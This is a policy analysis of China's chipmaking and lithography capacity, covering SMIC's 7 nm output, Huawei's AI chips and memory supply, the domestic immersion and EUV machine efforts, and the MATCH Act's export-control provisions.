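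SMIC publishes no yields, and the few estimates are not very solid. Morgan Stanley expected about 30% of SMIC's AI dies to work by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, but the article relies on an extract posted on social media. The American Enterprise Institute cites yields as low as 20% for SMIC's planned 5 nm process and costs 40% to 50% above TSMC's. A commercial foundry would have trouble selling wafers at these yields and costs, but Huawei can't order from TSMC and the Chinese government subsidizes the industry.

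### How many wafers one machine can process

An immersion machine running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour would make about 200,000 passes a month. Real machines stop for maintenance and mask changes, so if it runs 75% of the time, it makes about 150,000.

The number of immersion exposures per wafer is harder to estimate. If a 28 nm process has a dozen critical layers and each is exposed once, it needs 12 exposures for them. At 7 nm, the same dozen layers need 24 exposures if the fab exposes each twice, and 48 if it exposes each four times. The Kirin 9030 also has three layers of wires about 80 nm apart, which is about the closest spacing an immersion machine can print in one exposure. If those layers and the connections between them take six more exposures, the total is between 30 and 54. The wires above them are at least 128 nm apart, so a cheaper dry machine can print them.

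| | 28 nm | 7 nm, two exposures per critical layer | 7 nm, four exposures per critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 12 | 30 | 54 |
| Wafers a month, running nonstop | 16,700 | 6,700 | 3,700 |
| Wafers a month, running 75% of the time | 12,500 | 5,000 | 2,800 |

A machine that moves from 28 nm to 7 nm work therefore finishes only 22% to 40% as many wafers, though that is still thousands a month. A fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm would need roughly four to seven immersion machines, and one with a capacity of 60,000 would need 12 to 21. A real fab needs more, because it keeps spares and often sends a wafer back to the same machine to improve overlay.

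China has far more machines than this. In *Lithography War* (2026), @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, estimates that about 350 ASML immersion machines operate there. Most of them presumably print mature chips or memory, and some are too old for 7 nm work. Still, the number of machines in the country doesn't seem to have limited SMIC's 7 nm output.

### Getting finer work from older machines

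CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) argues that China's easy access to older immersion machines is a more serious problem than its attempts to build EUV machines. The method it describes, multipatterning, requires no change to the immersion machine.

Some fabs have gone further and altered the hardware, according to a Financial Times investigation published the same day and summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. The fabs bought wafer stages, optical parts, sensors and control systems on secondary markets, some from machines dismantled abroad. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, then installed them.

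The wafer stage is the table that carries the wafer under the lens. If it vibrates, expands with heat or stops slightly out of place, the new pattern doesn't line up with the previous one. A better stage and better sensors improve this alignment, called overlay, and a faster stage lets the machine process more wafers. These improvements don't change the wavelength or the lens, so the finest line one exposure can print stays the same.

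The NXT:1950i, a machine suited to 28 nm production, has an overlay error of 3 nm. A 7 nm process allows the machine about 2.5 nm, so cutting the error by half a nanometer would bring it within reach of 7 nm work. Older models can also run faster. SPIE's *Lithography continues to drive Moore's law* reports that ASML's engineers ran a 1950i at 230 wafers an hour, compared with the 175 usually quoted for it.

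ASML may maintain machines in China but may not raise their throughput by more than 1% or improve their overlay accuracy, according to Fudzilla, which also summarizes the Financial Times. ASML said it complies with the law and doesn't support upgrades the law doesn't permit. These limits don't bind the independent engineers in the same way, and inspectors would struggle to tell a replacement part from an improved one.

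It is less clear whether these upgrades work well. Asia Times points out that the stage, optics and software of an immersion machine are calibrated together, and that removing one part can ruin the calibration. Restoring it may require software keys that only ASML has. Sources told the Financial Times that the upgrades had reduced some of the costs of multipatterning, but nobody has published overlay measurements from an upgraded machine.

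### SMIC's advanced capacity

Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ by more than a factor of two. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), another SemiAnalysis report, estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It described these figures as conservative.

Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* (February 2026) cites two people who put China's output of advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers, apparently per month. China was aiming for 100,000 within one to two years, and one of the people mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030.

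Part of the difference may be that one source estimates capacity and the other output. A new production line can have all its machines and still produce few wafers while engineers work on its yield. The two sources may also define "advanced" differently. The lower figure comes from people with knowledge of the industry, and the higher one from analysts who follow equipment purchases and construction. No public record resolves the difference.

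Reports more consistently point to expansion. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity the following year, according to The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*. It also described three new plants for Huawei whose combined output could exceed SMIC's existing 7 nm production, although Huawei denied having plans for its own plants. Nikkei Asia's sources said that SMIC was copying its Shanghai production methods at its plants in Beijing.

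Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, has joined SMIC in 7 nm production and expects to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report summarized in heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. STEEL Team and colleagues write that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. Hua Hong used to make only mature chips, so it is an example of how a company that could freely buy equipment for older production can become an advanced chipmaker.

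Demand has grown faster than supply. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes 15 Chinese AI chip designers competing for space on SMIC's production lines. Officials help decide who gets it, and Huawei has priority. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices. Most of that capacity is for mature chips.

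### Huawei's AI chips

Huawei's AI chip shipments are a poor measure of what SMIC can make, because many of the chips contained foreign parts. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of American controls, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI says Huawei bought the wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo, for about $500 million. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found TSMC dies and memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

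Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, and they considered a widely reported figure of 200,000 far too low. They expected SMIC to make around 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for about a million 910Cs and almost half a million single-die 910Bs. Many of those dies would sit unused for lack of memory. As a rough check, the 7,000 wafers a month that Morgan Stanley assumed for AI chips would produce about 2 million dies a year, at 80 dies per wafer and a yield of 30%.

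For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascend chips. It worked out how many chips each source of memory could support and added them up, using a press report for the 950PR:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
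| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

The total is consistent with a Wall Street Journal report on Huawei's own expectations, though Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. Nvidia will sell an estimated 5.9 million AI chips in the same year, each far more powerful than Huawei's. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, while Nvidia's is equivalent to 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of the estimated range.

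These chips need little lithography. If all 1.5 million were Ascend 950s and each wafer yielded 25, Huawei would need 60,000 wafers a year, or 5,000 a month. One or two immersion machines could make all the exposures those wafers need. If each wafer yielded half as many chips, Huawei would need two to four machines.

### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

An AI processor spends much of its time moving data, so it needs memory that can keep up. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies placed beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of links. Without HBM, a good processor die sits idle much of the time.

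Huawei relied on stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its AI chips. The United States announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that month alone, by Patel and colleagues' count, and China accumulated about 13 million from all suppliers. Each Huawei 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million is enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026.

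The main domestic supplier of HBM is the DRAM maker CXMT. It can process about 250,000 wafers a month but was devoting only some 5,000 to HBM at the end of 2025, according to SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch AI uses. SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 a month by the end of 2026. To make HBM, CXMT has to drill tiny vertical channels through each die, fill them with copper, grind the die thin and stack it with others, and more immersion machines wouldn't help with any of these steps. A faulty die can spoil a whole stack.

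Immersion machines do matter for the DRAM itself. Ball told Congress that all of China's HBM, like every Huawei AI processor, depends on ASML immersion machines. CXMT has made considerable progress with them. STEEL Team and colleagues found Samsung memory in some Kirin 9030 phones and CXMT memory, about one generation behind Samsung's, in others. CXMT announced mass production of its next generation of memory in September 2026, according to Ma (2026), *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

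In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend chips, and that Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascend chips without more foreign HBM. The first prediction is close to Epoch AI's later figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. In the second, they underestimated Huawei, which designed the 950PR to work with slower memory of the kind found in phones. The 950PR has less than half the memory bandwidth of the related 950DT, but Huawei intends it for reading users' prompts when running an AI model, which takes more calculation and moves less data than writing the answers.

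That design partly explains why analysts disagree about the bottleneck. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis blame memory, while Liang and Li blame SMIC's 7 nm capacity. Memory limits Huawei, which has first claim on SMIC's wafers. Smaller designers, which get wafers after Huawei, may well run short of wafers before memory, and any chip that doesn't use HBM makes logic capacity more important.

YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, depends less on fine lithography than CXMT does. Flash makers increase storage mostly by stacking more layers of memory cells, which they do with etching and deposition tools. YMTC already bonds finished wafers face to face, copper pad to copper pad, and Huawei wants to use the same technique to stack two layers of processor circuits. Huawei reports that stacking raised the transistor density of its 2026 phone chip by 54%, but it calculates this by dividing the transistors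 in both layers by the area of one. Each layer is still made with the same immersion process. Large AI chips run hotter and have lower yields, and Huawei doesn't plan to stack them until 2030.

### What EUV would have changed

In 2026 SMIC was still not mass-producing chips as dense as those TSMC had made for Huawei in 2020. STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimeter, about the same as TSMC's N5. SMIC would probably have to use quadruple patterning for wires it now makes with double patterning, and they expect the move to N+4 to be harder than the previous one.

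The lack of EUV machines likely caused much of this delay, but it isn't the only cause. SMIC was already years behind TSMC in 2019, and since 2022 it has had trouble buying American etching and deposition tools. Even with EUV machines, it would have needed time to learn to use them. SMIC's N+3 process also reached N6 density without EUV. Up to that density, the Dutch refusal seems to have raised SMIC's costs, slowed its progress and lowered its yields more than it limited the density of its chips.

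Immersion machines made all of SMIC's advanced production possible, but it is much less clear how much of that production depended on machines sold after governments began restricting them in 2023. By the arithmetic above, producing 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month takes a few dozen machines at most, even with generous spares, and China had bought many before the restrictions began. The later purchases probably mattered more for mature chips, memory and lines that weren't yet running in 2026.

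In trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM. According to Patel and colleagues, the officials didn't ask for lithography machines. They may have thought they couldn't get EUV machines, and Chinese fabs could still buy the NXT:1980i.

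## China's attempts to build its own lithography machines

By late 2026 a state-owned company in Shanghai was building China's first immersion machines, but there was no sign that any fab was using them to make chips for sale. China's only known EUV machine was a prototype that produced light but no chips.

### The targets

The Chinese government set target dates for producing both types of machine in September 2015, about three years before American officials began pressing the Netherlands over EUV. According to CSIS, a technical roadmap for the industrial plan Made in China 2025 called for China to produce immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. It also called for Chinese companies to supply half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020.

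SMEE, the Shanghai company that long led China's effort to build its own lithography machines, was founded in 2002, when a state research program assigned it to build a dry ArF machine. SMEE fell well short, and the government tried again in 2008, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026.

China missed its target date for immersion machines by about a year and a half, if press reports that production began in mid-2026 are right. How close it is to the goal depends on whether success means a prototype, a trial or volume production. A prototype shows that a design can work. In a trial, a fab runs wafers through the machine so that its engineers and the toolmaker can find and fix faults. In volume production, the fab relies on the machine to make thousands of wafers a month for paying customers. News reports also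 use "mass production" when a toolmaker starts building several copies of a machine, even if no fab uses one regularly.

| Machine | Builder | Stage by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dry machines for coarser layers | SMEE | Volume production, by SMEE's account |
| SSA800 immersion machine | SMEE | Prototype at most |
| 28 nm-class immersion machine | Aishengna, using Yuliangsheng's and SMEE's engineers | On trial |
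| EUV machine | State project in Shenzhen, coordinated by Huawei | Prototype |

### SMEE's dry machines

SMEE has mostly sold i-line machines, which use 365 nm light from a lamp. Most of these were for packaging, the step that encloses finished chips and connects them to other parts. In the early 2010s, SMEE earned about $50 million from a machine using 248 nm krypton fluoride (KrF) light, then dropped it for lack of demand. AI Futures Project found no commercial sales of SMEE's 90 nm dry ArF machine, the SSA600, after the 2011 prototype, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that the machine was in mass production by May 2025.

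In November 2026, SMEE claimed that Chinese suppliers provide more than 90% of the key components in its machines for fabs, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). SMEE also said that its dry machines had processed more than 10 million wafers. If it was counting each pass of a wafer through a machine, one fast ASML machine running nonstop could do the same work in about four years, so SMEE's presence in fabs would be real but small.

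SMEE has promised an immersion machine, the SSA800, for years, but there are more rumors about it than evidence. In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced online that the company had built a 28 nm machine, then deleted the post. Hutcheson noted in *The Chip Insider* that comments about the machine also disappeared from WeChat. Two years later a government contract for an SMEE machine with "800" in its model number revived the rumors, but that machine was a KrF model with a resolution of 110 nm and overlay of 15 nm. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* recommends caution about all such announcements, because claims that China could make 5 nm chips on its own machines had circulated for years and proved false.

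### The immersion machine on trial

Yuliangsheng, a newer company founded in 2022 and affiliated with the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier, got further. SMIC had begun testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine by September 2025, according to the Financial Times, which compared the design to ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from 2008.

On July 27, 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, published by Reuters the next day, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which had absorbed engineering teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Potkin's source said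 the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

All of this information comes from a few unnamed people. Aishengna has no website, and no one has shown the machine in public or published its speed or overlay. Reports differ on whether fabs have received any machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on July 30 that Aishengna had delivered the first five. Two days earlier, Potkin had written that deliveries were expected during the year.

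Five machines are less than 4% of the roughly 130 immersion machines that ASML ships in a year, but the Chinese program could become larger than that share suggests. By the earlier calculation, one ASML machine can handle the immersion layers of about 12,500 wafers a month at 28 nm, so 20 Chinese machines working at half that rate could handle 125,000. It is unclear whether they can come close to that rate. JP Morgan analysts quoted by Potkin pointed out that volume manufacturing depends on yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafers.

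Tom's Hardware repeats a claim that the machine can reach 7 nm through multipatterning. Any immersion machine with a good enough lens has the resolution for that, but one with the NXT:1950i's overlay would not align layers quite accurately enough for a 7 nm process.

### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a government project in Shenzhen completed an EUV prototype in early 2025. A team of former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. Some of them worked under false names. China's wider campaign to recruit chip experts offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).

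China's prototype EUV machine fills nearly a whole factory floor, while an ASML machine is about the size of a school bus. The prototype generates EUV light but had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Making those first chips would still be well short of volume production. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the technology did not reach commercial chipmaking until 2019.

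The builders depend heavily on foreign parts. They salvage some from older ASML machines, buy others secondhand, and sometimes use chains of intermediary companies to hide the buyer. Reuters also reported that the prototype contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it knew of no such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. Scavenged parts may be enough for one prototype, but building dozens of machines would require regular suppliers.

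### The allegation of June 2026

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that the American government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) relays the Bloomberg report that made the meetings public. ASML replied that it "has never shipped an EUV machine to China", or any component or equipment specially designed for one. It also said that each machine weighs about 180 metric tons and needs constant servicing, so a customer could hardly move one, let alone run it, without ASML noticing.

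The American government has published no evidence, and the Commerce Department didn't answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof. Senior officials, speaking anonymously, said there were signs that ASML was not acting in good faith. They also mentioned exports of EUV-related equipment, which ASML also denies, but wouldn't share the evidence because they considered it too sensitive. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some people in the industry ridiculed the idea because the machines travel in large cargo planes and need extensive installation and calibration.

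The officials may have had the Shenzhen prototype in mind, though they haven't said so. ASML's denial covers only what ASML shipped, so others could still have sold parts of old machines to China. But a prototype with salvaged parts is very different from a complete, working ASML machine. SMIC's chips don't support the allegation either, because teardowns are consistent with multipatterning on immersion machines. The teardowns can't rule out a machine in a research laboratory, so ASML is left having to prove that no such machine exists.

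### The hard parts

An immersion machine's laser fires thousands of pulses a second while the wafer moves beneath the lens. Each spot on the wafer needs a certain amount of light, so a weak or slow laser forces the machine to slow down. Three foreign companies, including ASML's subsidiary Cymer, have more than 80% of the market for these lasers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026). The Chinese supplier RSLaser has a prototype that fires 4,000 pulses a second, but it is meant for 90 nm- and 65 nm-class machines.

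EUV light is much harder to make. According to Tom's Hardware, one Chinese team converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into usable EUV light and needs about 5.5% to be commercially viable, while another has reached about 100 watts, compared with ASML's 600. If 2% of the light reaches the wafer, as in ASML's machines, the wafer would receive 2 watts from the Chinese source and 12 from ASML's, so the same exposure would take six times as long with the Chinese source.

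Optics may be the hardest part to replace. ASML gets its lenses and mirrors from a subsidiary of the German company Zeiss. ASML owns 24.9% of the subsidiary, which makes EUV optics only for ASML, so a Chinese toolmaker can't order the same parts. SMEE says it has domestic lenses for its dry machines, but an immersion lens has to focus a much wider cone of light with the same precision. According to Reuters, optics are the main reason the Shenzhen prototype lags behind ASML's machines.

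The wafer stage has to be fast and accurate. ASML's NXT:1980Fi processes 330 wafers an hour, one every 11 seconds. A wafer takes roughly 100 exposures, so the machine has about a tenth of a second to move the wafer into place, scan it under the lens and reverse direction. Each pattern still has to land within 2.5 nm of its target. A slower stage has more time to settle, so a Chinese machine could align patterns accurately in a slow demonstration but not at production speed.

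To use a lithography machine, a fab also needs a "track", which coats the wafer with resist before exposure and develops the resist afterward. Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market for tracks in 2022. The Chinese version is good enough for 28 nm chips. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the resist for immersion lithography, and Japanese companies dominate that market.

TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) reports that most parts in the new immersion machine are Chinese but some critical ones come from Japan, and that delays at Chinese suppliers slowed production in 2026. No report identifies the Japanese parts. Tom's Hardware considers Chinese replacements weakest in lasers and precision optics. The machine is therefore still exposed to foreign controls, including the 2026 bill's restrictions on components.

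### How long it might take

Forecasts seem further apart than they are because they concern different milestones.

| Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| High-volume production of immersion machines | 2028 to 2031 | UBS, a Swiss bank |
| Immersion machines in large-scale use for 7 nm chips | 2032 to 2038 | AI Futures Project |
| EUV machines in large-scale use for 5 nm chips | 2037 to 2044 | AI Futures Project |

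TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports a UBS estimate that Chinese companies could build immersion machines in quantity in two to five years. UBS doubts that China will develop EUV machines within a decade.

AI Futures Project based its forecast on ASML's history. It judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 immersion prototype to be about where ASML was in 2007. ASML took 8 years from that point to reach the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC began 7 nm production 3 years later, which gives 2033 to 2036 for China. A second method starts from the founding of SMEE or its first KrF machine and gives a wider range of 2032 to 2038. The EUV dates come from the same two methods.

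The forecast is based on the history of one company, ASML, which is weak evidence for how long China will take. China could be faster because it knows which of ASML's approaches worked, has hired some of ASML's engineers and can take its machines apart. AI tools may also speed up the research. But China could also be slower, because ASML had world-class suppliers and worked closely with TSMC, Samsung and Intel. The forecast came out before the reports about Aishengna, but it already assumed that Yuliangsheng might start mass production in 2027, so those reports move the schedule up by perhaps a year.

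Chinese insiders don't seem to expect much faster progress. An article by Chinese academics and industry executives proposed stable production at 14 nm and only a trial line at 7 nm using fully domestic equipment. AI Futures Project describes the article as a sign of what the national plan to 2030 might contain.

### Does denial speed up Chinese toolmaking?

In October 2026, ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told reporters that passing the MATCH Act, the bill to put all immersion machines under a countrywide presumption of denial, would speed up China's development of competing technology. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays the remark from Reuters. Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026) adds that Dassen hoped American politicians would see after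 the November elections that the bill was a bad idea. ASML has an obvious interest in this argument because it would lose sales under the bill, but the reasoning is still worth considering.

A new toolmaker needs fabs to run real wafers through its machines so that it can find their faults. Chinese fabs have mostly refused. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its fab. As long as a fab can buy from ASML, it gets better yields and more wafers by doing so. A presumption of denial would remove that option and give Aishengna customers with no other supplier.

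State funding for Chinese lithography machines is already available. Aishengna started with 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) in registered capital from state-owned shareholders, and the third phase of China's national chip fund, worth about $47.5 billion, is shifting toward lithography and chip design software.

The market for other chipmaking tools gives some support to ASML's view. According to the Chinese industry association, the share of equipment that Chinese fabs bought from domestic toolmakers rose from about 10% to 35% in the three years to 2025, after the United States tightened its controls in 2022. The share passed 40% in etching and deposition, where American companies had been strong suppliers, but was only 18% in lithography, where fabs could still buy most of what they wanted from ASML. But lithography machines are also harder to copy, which could explain much of the difference.

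CSIS replies that China would pursue its own machines whatever the United States did, as the 2015 targets suggest. China came to dominate solar cells and the equipment for making them without any American controls. Research spending by Chinese toolmakers grew quickly before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. The controls also directly harmed those companies, which lost legal access to American parts and expertise. CSIS concedes that the controls made Chinese officials and companies more eager for domestic tools. In 2019, before any significant controls applied to it, the memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people to remove American technology from its supply chain.

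But the early targets don't settle ASML's claim, which is about speed. CSIS's figures on research spending are more relevant, but they stop in 2024, before much of the rise to 35%. A second part of the reply is that Chinese fabs prefer imported machines while they can get them, and the House Select Committee on the CCP found them buying immersion machines aggressively. That preference explains why the controls so far have done little to advance Chinese lithography. It also helps ASML's case against the bill, because denial would push fabs that would rather import toward Aishengna.

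The Chinese government can also push fabs toward domestic machines even without US export controls. Since the end of 2025 it has required chipmakers adding capacity to get at least half of the equipment for it from Chinese suppliers. A fab could apparently meet this requirement with etching, deposition and cleaning tools and keep buying its lithography machines from ASML, so Tom's Hardware seems to overstate the rule's effect when it writes that the rule guarantees the new lithography machines a customer base. The government could prevent this by setting a separate quota for lithography.

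@lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous lithography engineer, thinks continued imports are the best way to hold Chinese toolmakers back. The engineer argues that Nikon's immersion machines are as good as ASML's, yet even Nikon can't get them into advanced fabs, so a beginner has no chance while ASML is in the market. The engineer adds that if ASML had to abandon the roughly 350 immersion machines it has in China, Aishengna could take over their maintenance, copy their parts and collect operating data that even the fabs can't see. What happened to SMEE is consistent with the argument about competition. The argument about abandoned machines applies more to a ban on servicing than to a presumption of denial for new sales, and China can already take machines apart. The operating data might be a real gain, but no public evidence shows how much it would help.

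Tom's Hardware suggests watching for production wafers from an Aishengna machine with published throughput and yield, delivery of close to 20 machines in 2027, and a first exposed wafer from the EUV prototype. These would show China's progress but not what caused it. A better test of the cause would compare fabs that can still buy the NXT:1980i with fabs that can't. If only the restricted fabs adopt Aishengna's machines, denial is probably driving demand. If unrestricted fabs adopt them at the same rate, state pressure or better machines would be a more likely explanation.

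Dry machines provide another comparison, because Chinese fabs can import them freely for most purposes. If China's immersion machines make progress after a countrywide denial while its dry machines don't, ASML's argument would look much stronger. Similar progress in both would support CSIS's view that China's own policy determines how quickly its machines progress.

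## 2025 to 2026: the bill for a countrywide presumption of denial

A Chinese fab that makes only mature chips can still buy the NXT:1980i, but a bill in Congress would largely end such sales. In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP recommended countrywide controls on older immersion machines. On April 2, 2026, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act. Five Republicans and five Democrats cosponsored it.

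Baumgartner soon softened the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), dated April 20, rewrote the entire bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 16, proposed adding a further revision to the annual defense bill. Congress passes a defense bill nearly every year, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might never get a vote on their own. The defense bill that House leaders released on December 8 contains a version of the act.

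### Two kinds of control

The June amendment combines a countrywide control on certain equipment with an end-user control on certain factories.

The countrywide control would apply to "key chokepoint" equipment, which generally means machines and components that no "country of concern" makes in high volume at a quality comparable to American and allied products. The countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State could add others. Sending such equipment anywhere in one of these countries, or moving it between buyers within one, would require a license, and officials would presume denial. A fab making 28 nm chips for washing machines would therefore face the same presumption as SMIC's 7 nm lines.

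The exception covers foreign-owned fabs that already exist when the act becomes law, if the company that owns and operates the fab and its ultimate parent are both headquartered outside the countries of concern. The South Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo (부산일보) reports in *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) that the December bill has a very similar exception, which it expects to cover the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix. A plant that either company built later wouldn't qualify, and an existing plant would lose the exception if a Chinese company bought it. The exception only keeps these plants out of the new countrywide control and doesn't restore the license-free treatment that some of them had until the end of 2025.

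The end-user control covers fewer recipients but many more items. It applies to almost anything the United States can bring under its export rules, from a dry lithography machine to a spare valve, if the destination is a "key semiconductor manufacturing facility". That term covers any fab in China that makes advanced chips, with the same exception for foreign owners. It also covers any facility of SMIC, CXMT or YMTC that already faces certain American restrictions, and any facility of a Chinese company that makes chipmaking equipment.

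The June amendment would be a large change for SMIC. Since 2020, officials have reviewed most of what it buys for mature chips case by case. The amendment would have them presume denial for goods going to its older fabs too, because the definition depends on who owns a fab, not what it makes. That would also remove much of the advantage of ordering a tool for a mature-chip fab next door to an advanced one.

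Hua Hong would face fewer restrictions than the three named companies because only its advanced fabs would count as key facilities. It could keep buying etching and deposition tools for its mature fabs if the countrywide control didn't cover those tools, but it couldn't easily get more immersion machines for any of its fabs.

### Dropping the overlay test

The American control list sorts immersion machines by overlay, and entry 3B993.f.1 covers the looser of its two bands. To fall under the entry, a machine must be able to print features of 45 nm or less (parameter b.1) and have a dedicated chuck overlay above 1.50 nm and no higher than 2.40 nm (parameter b.2). The June amendment adopts the entry "excluding the parameters described in 3B993.f.1.b.2", which leaves only the resolution test.

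Every modern immersion machine passes that test, and no dry machine does. The amendment also covers everything under entry 3B001, which includes EUV machines and the stricter immersion band.

| Machine | Overlay | American control list | June amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry ArF | Not relevant | Outside | Outside |
| NXT:1950i | 3 nm | Outside | Countrywide control |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | Looser band | Countrywide control |
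| NXT:2000i and later | 1.4 nm or less | Stricter band | Countrywide control |
| EUV | Not relevant | Controlled | Countrywide control |

The upper limit of 2.40 nm matters more than it may seem to. It looks harmless if one assumes that only old machines exceed it and that toolmakers will keep improving. But an April 2026 letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio raised the problem of new ASML models that fall outside the parameters. (The letter bears a 2025 date, evidently by mistake, since it cites reporting from January 2026.)

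Suppose a toolmaker offers a new immersion machine with a guaranteed dedicated chuck overlay of 2.5 nm, just outside the looser band's 2.4 nm limit. On paper, it would count as a machine for mature chips, but it has the same lens and light as a 1980i and prints equally fine lines. Its overlay may also be better than 2.5 nm if the seller set the guarantee cautiously, and Chinese fabs have reportedly replaced stages and sensors on older machines to improve overlay. If the rule had no overlay test, the seller could not avoid it by designing a machine to miss the limit.

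Baumgartner's original bill closed the gap more plainly, by covering all deep ultraviolet immersion machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Both versions cover the same machines among those now on the market. The later wording has one advantage for the bill's supporters. It refers to the control list as it stood on January 1, 2026, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) couldn't narrow the act's coverage by rewriting the entry.

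The listed tools are also a minimum. Officials can add another tool only if they find that no country of concern makes a comparable product in high volume, so a Chinese company that did so would free its foreign competitors from the control. The natural reading of the definition is that immersion machines, which are listed, stay under control whatever Aishengna achieves.

### From enactment to American controls

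The act gives allied governments time to adopt matching controls before the United States imposes its own on their companies. The June amendment sets this timetable:

| Days after enactment | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | American officials open talks with allied supplier countries |
| 90 | Officials finish a review of which equipment and factories to control |
| 120 | Officials report to Congress on the talks |
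| 180 | Officials report on the controls in force |
| 240 | Commerce publishes rules for American equipment; officials certify that allies have matching controls, or list those that don't |
| 300 | Latest date for the certification or list, if Commerce uses its one extension |

An allied supplier country is any country outside the countries of concern that produces key chokepoint equipment. The Netherlands and Japan qualify. Germany could too, because the definition of equipment includes components and Zeiss makes ASML's optics there. Officials can give the certification only if all of these countries have acted, so one holdout would prevent it. In that case, however, the American controls would apply only to exports from the countries on the list and from countries of concern.

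The Netherlands could satisfy the act without copying the American wording, because allies may use "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect". Dutch policy on EUV machines would presumably qualify, since it keeps them out of China without a published presumption of denial. Case-by-case review of the 1980i, with approvals for mature fabs, presumably would not meet that standard.

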